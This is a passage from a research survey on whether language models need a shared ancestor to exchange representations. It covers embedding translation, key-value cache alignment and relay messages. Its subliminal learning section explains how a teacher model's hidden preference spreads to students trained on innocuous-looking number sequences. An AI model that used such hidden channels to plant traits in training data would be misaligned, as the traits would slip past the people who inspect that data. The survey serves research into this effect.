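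Jha and colleagues don't attribute the match to common starting weights, but that is the most likely explanation, because networks with the same architecture and separate random starts would normally have their neurons in different orders. The inherited coordinates also persisted through a lot of further training, since E5 started from BERT's weights and was then trained on about 270 million pairs of related texts.

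On Wikipedia passages, translation removes most of the difference between related and unrelated pairs. With Dar's near-rotation, the difference almost disappears, and all 20 combinations score between 0.96 and 1.00. Medical records look like a counterexample, because after translation with vec2vec the related pairs average 0.69 and the unrelated ones 0.21.

But vec2vec also harmed the related pairs. Their average accuracy on medical records was 0.90 before translation, and from E5 to GTE it fell from 0.98 to 0.60. A translator trained on Wikipedia can evidently do poorly on medical text even when the untranslated vectors work well. The unrelated pairs' low scores may therefore come from the translator rather than a lack of common structure. A map fitted on paired medical records could settle this.

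### Caches from related and unrelated models

*Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment* (Dery, Yahav and colleagues, 2026) studies small language models, some more closely related than others. A transformer stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every token at every layer, and uses them when it processes later tokens. These vectors make up its key-value cache. In the experiments, one model processes the beginning of a text, a translator converts its cache, and a second model uses the converted cache to predict the rest of the text without processing the beginning itself.

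Each model has two adapters, one that converts its cache into a shared space and one that converts back. The adapters are small transformers, each about a quarter of the size of the model it serves. Dery and colleagues kept the models frozen and trained the adapters to improve the receiver's predictions. They tried four kinds of pool:

- two checkpoints from one training run
- a Russian and a Spanish model fine-tuned from one parent
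- three models that differed only in their random start
- a model with 100 million parameters and one with 400 million, trained separately

Translation worked in all four, and the receivers came close to their usual loss or improved on it. Translation therefore didn't require a common ancestor, at least for models this small. The experiments don't show how much an ancestor helps, because the pools also differed in model size, language and the length of the translated text.

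Because the adapters are so large, much of the result might be due to the translator. But Dery and colleagues also tried a plain linear map between two 200-million-parameter models trained from different random initializations. The table gives the receiver's loss on the rest of the text.

| Receiver | Own cache | Other model's cache, unchanged | Linear map | Smallest nonlinear adapters | Largest nonlinear adapters |
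|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 3.089 | 4.941 | 3.090 | 3.076 | 3.056 |
| Second model | 3.117 | 3.967 | 3.110 | 3.110 | 3.076 |

Without a map, the first model gave the correct next token about 16% of its usual probability, on a geometric average. The linear map eliminated this drop. It had 269 million parameters, more than either model, because it expanded the cache eightfold on the way into the shared space. But the product of two matrices is a single matrix, so each direction is equivalent to one matrix for keys and one for values. Judging by the parameter count, each of these would have about 4 million entries.

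This is some of the best evidence that unrelated language models can work together through a matrix. It has the usual weakness of maps trained on the task, which is that the adapters can themselves improve performance. When Dery and colleagues sent a model's own cache into the shared space and back, the model's predictions sometimes improved.

Shen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* that such gains can be misleading. They trained linear maps that add vectors from a large model, the sender, to those of a small model while both read a question. As controls, they replaced the sender's vectors with ones that did not depend on the question or came from an unrelated question, used the small model as its own sender, or trained it with no sender. On a chemistry test, the real sender beat every control by a wide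 margin. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, every control did about as well as the real sender, so the gain there may have come entirely from training.

Dery and colleagues' receivers depend more on the sender because they never process the beginning of the text themselves. But they do process the rest, and the comparison of maps includes no receiver that gets neither the beginning nor its translation, so it is unclear how much of the low loss depends on the translated part.

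### Messages between copies of one model

A common ancestor doesn't guarantee compatible vectors if the relevant layers came later. In *Portable Semantics, Private Dialects*, Marincat (2026) trained six systems, each a relay of four copies of the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. Each copy reads its own part of an arithmetic problem and passes on a message of two vectors with 896 entries each. The answer is one of 17 numbers, so random guessing has an accuracy of 0.059.

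All six systems use the same frozen Qwen weights but differ in the parts trained on top, including the layers that write and read the messages. Marincat replaced a message in one system with another system's message for the same number, then checked whether the receiving system still reached the right answer.

In two pairs of systems, which make up four of the 30 ordered pairs, the trained parts of both systems had the same starting weights but saw the training problems in a different order. Without a map, the systems in one pair used each other's messages with perfect accuracy in both directions. In the other pair, accuracy fell as low as 0.875 in one direction and 0.750 in the other in the worst test conditions.

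The remaining 26 ordered pairs had different starting weights, and all fell well short of Marincat's standard of at least 0.90 accuracy in every condition. Their average accuracy was 0.041 without a map, 0.356 with an orthogonal map, 0.199 with an affine map and 0.103 with a small nonlinear network.

This may not contradict the idea that a map can replace an ancestor, because Marincat fitted the maps on messages for only nine of the 17 numbers and tested them on the other eight. After centring, the average vectors of nine numbers span at most eight of the 896 dimensions. If a system gives every number its own unrelated direction, those nine pairs give no information about where the map should send the other eight. If both systems arrange the 17 numbers around a circle, nine are enough to place the rest. The accuracy of 0.356 is six times chance, which suggests that the systems share part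 of their arrangement.

The more flexible maps also did worse, which fits this explanation, since they usually do worse with too little data. For the nine fitted numbers, the orthogonal map was nearly perfect, scoring 0.998 on average even at points in the relay that Marincat had not used for the fit. So the receiver can work with rotated messages when the fit has covered the number being sent. Marincat therefore doesn't conclude that these systems are impossible to align.

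All six systems in the experiment descend from one pretrained model, but their messages were compatible without a map only when the layers that write and read them also started from the same weights. Even then, messages were not always compatible. In a later case study, Marincat compared two systems with identical starting weights and the same sequence of training problems. The copies in the first system could see the whole problem, with marks showing which part belonged to which copy, while those in the second saw only their own part. At the first two points in the relay, messages from one system were nearly useless to the other, with accuracies of 0.04 to 0.08. Part of the reason is that the first system's messages were also hard to reuse from one problem to the next within that system.

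### A preference that passes through numbers

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and co-authors described in 2025, is the strongest case for an effect of shared ancestry that no map removes. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains, they told a language model (the teacher) to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it continue number sequences like "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned another model (the student) on these numbers. The student often came to name the same animal as its favourite, although the numbers never mention it. In the original experiments, this largely required the teacher and student to share a base model.

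Cloud and co-authors also proved a theorem that links the effect to shared starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarizes the theorem as saying that, under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher. A simple case with squared error shows why.

1. Teacher and student start from the same weights θ. Fine-tuning changes the teacher's weights by a small amount δ, which makes it like owls.
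2. Take any input, such as a list of numbers. Let *J* be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes a little. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*δ.
3. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference moves the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*δ, where η is a small positive number.
4. The dot product of this movement with the teacher's change is ηδᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*δ = η‖*J*δ‖², which can't be negative.

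Suppose a model has two weights, δ is proportional to (1, 2), and the only output for some list of numbers depends equally on both weights, so *J* = (1, 1). The teacher's and student's outputs differ by 1 + 2 = 3 units, and the student moves in the direction (3, 3). The dot product of (3, 3) and (1, 2) is 9, which is positive, so the student moves partly towards the teacher. If δ was itself a gradient step that increased the preference for owls, this movement also increases the student's preference for owls, even though the list of numbers had nothing to do with owls.

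The argument fails for a student that starts from different weights θ′. The difference between the two models' outputs is then no longer *J*δ and mostly reflects other differences between the models, so the student's step need not line up with a step towards liking owls.

### Why a map between activations doesn't help

Different coordinates alone don't explain why the unrelated student fails to learn the preference. A student whose neurons were a reordered copy of the common starting network would learn it just as well, because every training step would be the same except for the order of the neurons. The effect depends on how a network's weights happen to connect numbers with owls, and a map between activations doesn't change those connections. The student also learns from ordinary numbers, which both models can already process, so there is no vector to translate.

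Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction to love an animal acts mainly by adding one steering vector to the teacher's activations. When they removed this vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, students picked up almost none of the preference for the animal. When the vector is left in, fine-tuning gives the student a vector closely aligned with the teacher's.

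Adding such a vector makes the model talk about owls, an effect that would be much the same in any model. It also makes some numbers slightly more likely, and which numbers those are depends on accidental details of the particular model. The training data contain only this second effect, so the student can recover the vector from them only if the vector makes the same numbers more likely in the student.

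Blank and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. For each of ten traits, they steered each model with its own vector for that trait and measured how well it then predicted number sequences from a teacher with the trait. Steering improved predictions most reliably when the same model had written the numbers. Steering OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

A linear map might still transfer a fondness for owls as a steering direction, as Sadeghi and Becker did for truthfulness and sentiment between model families. This requires access to both models' activations. It would move the meaningful part of the vector, but it wouldn't make one model's numbers informative to another.

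### Exceptions to the rule

Later experiments show that a common base is not strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of students on numbers, using several versions of two small language models, Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B. They compared each student with controls that had learned from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control, and the median rise among those students in percentage points. "Data" means the order of the training data for Pythia and the collection of text for OLMo.

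| Teacher and student have | Pythia, students above all controls | Pythia, median rise | OLMo, students above all controls | OLMo, median rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same finished model as their base | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same random start, different data | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different random start, same data | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Different start and different data | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

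The effect occurred in every row, and Tang and colleagues also found it between models of different sizes and between Pythia and OLMo. It was far stronger, though, when both models came from the same finished checkpoint. Sharing only the random start preserved little of the effect, even when the two Pythia models were trained on the same texts in a different order. This resembles Frankle and colleagues' finding that copies of a network usually can't be averaged if they split before any training. For OLMo, sharing the training text preserved slightly more of the effect than sharing the random start.

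Larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with a preference for cats generated a million number sequences. After training on these sequences, students based on the same Qwen model named the cat in 57% to 80% of their answers, depending on the settings, compared with a few percent for Llama students. Llama had not named the cat in any of 1,000 answers before training, so even a few percent was an increase. The paper also notes that other researchers passed traits between model families more easily through ordinary language than through numbers.

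Skills can pass this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen3.6 student became up to 32.5 percentage points better at counting letters after training on unrelated answers from a teacher that was good at it. A student based on Nemotron, another company's model, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Training Nemotron directly on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the skill.

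When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for those that shared the teacher's base. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This transfer is easier to explain, because the probabilities include those of the animal's name. When they kept only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and removed all animal names, the effect became much weaker even when the teacher and student shared a base. With a similar restriction, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M.

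### What the translator costs

For exchanging representations, then, a common ancestor mainly removes the need to learn and store a linear map. For one pair of models, this map is small. Qwen2.5-7B's vectors have 3,584 entries and Llama3-8B's have 4,096, so a matrix between them has 3,584 × 4,096, or about 14.7 million, entries. That is about 0.2% of the number of parameters in either model, and it takes up about 29 megabytes at two bytes per entry.

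Producing the paired data also takes little compute if one can run both models. A model uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so producing Gorbett and Jana's 1.55 million token pairs with both models takes about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations. A GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about eight minutes.

Nonlinear adapters need many more parameters. Each of Dery and colleagues' adapters was a quarter the size of the model. If that ratio held for a model with 8 billion parameters, its two adapters would have about 4 billion in total.

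A common space reduces the number of maps needed to translate between many models. Translating directly between *n* models takes *n*(*n* − 1) maps, while a common space takes 2*n*, one in and one out for each model. For 30 models, that is 60 maps instead of 870. If the maps are orthogonal, only half of them have to be learned, because the inverse of an orthogonal map is its transpose.

A common space also makes it easier to add a model. Dery and colleagues trained adapters for a fourth model using only two of the three models already in the pool. The new model could then exchange caches with the third, and predictions were only slightly worse than in the directions used for training. All four models had different random initializations, so the result is also evidence that one space can serve several unrelated networks.

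Covering every kind of input a learned map will be used on takes an amount of work that is harder to estimate than any other part of fitting the map. Models with a shared ancestor avoid this work because they inherit the same coordinates, although fine-tuning can still change how a model represents a particular kind of text.

If fine-tuned models mostly keep their parent's coordinates, a map between two parents might also work between their descendants. We would then need one map per pair of families instead of one per pair of models. None of these experiments tested this idea.

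### Shared data and shared tokenizers

Most pairs of "independent" networks still have something in common, such as their training data. Dery and colleagues' models had different random starts but learned from the same mixture of English, Russian and Spanish web text and used the same vocabulary. The GPT-2 and Pythia pairs that Chen and colleagues stitched together also had the same training data and tokenizer within each pair. These experiments show that two networks don't need a common ancestor to be compatible, but they can't show that the networks would be compatible without common data.

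Training on the same data isn't enough to give two models common coordinates. *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training* reports that E5 and GTR were both fine-tuned on MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and passages, and on Natural Questions, which is also the source of the passages on which Jha and colleagues trained and tested vec2vec. But without translation, E5 and GTR matched no better than guessing, and translations between them had the two lowest scores of all 20 combinations. E5 and GTE, which have a common ancestor, needed no translation.

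Data may matter more for whether a simple map exists. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, compared 44 vision and language models after fitting a rotation to each pair. For two concepts such as "dog" and "cat", they tested whether the step from one to the other points in the same direction in both models. The average cosine similarity between these steps was 0.91 for two language models, 0.73 for two vision models and 0.49 for a vision model and a language model. In a related test on individual images and captions, the average similarity was near zero for untrained networks, so the agreement comes from training, not the architecture.

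The lower score for mixed pairs fits the idea that common data produce common structure, but the two kinds of model also differ in their objectives and architectures. The maps were also less restricted than "rotation" suggests, because Shang and colleagues first rescaled each model's vectors to vary equally in every direction, which removes differences in stretching.

Shang and colleagues also found that after fine-tuning, a model's vectors for individual inputs stay similar to the original model's, but the steps from one input's vector to another's agree less. Closely matching vectors may therefore be partly inherited from the common ancestor, and they can hide changes in how a model relates its inputs to each other.

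Tokenizers are a separate confound for language models. Gorbett and Jana's joined models worked much better when the two tokenizers split text similarly. Models from one family usually share a tokenizer as well as other features, so an advantage for related models could come from the tokenizer. Family seems to matter little when only the token vectors have to match, since Kielian and colleagues found Gemma-2 and Qwen3 about equally good donors for Gemma-3.

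Tang and colleagues' grid of models is a good starting point for a cleaner test, because it varies the random start and the training data separately. One could fit the same linear map to every pair in the grid, using the same number of paired tokens, and measure the stitching penalty. The models' histories would need checking first, because Tang and colleagues found that the published Pythia variants that were supposed to differ in their starting weights had been initialized with the same random seed. They had to train two new models. Anyone who treated the published variants as unrelated would have been comparing networks with the same starting weights.
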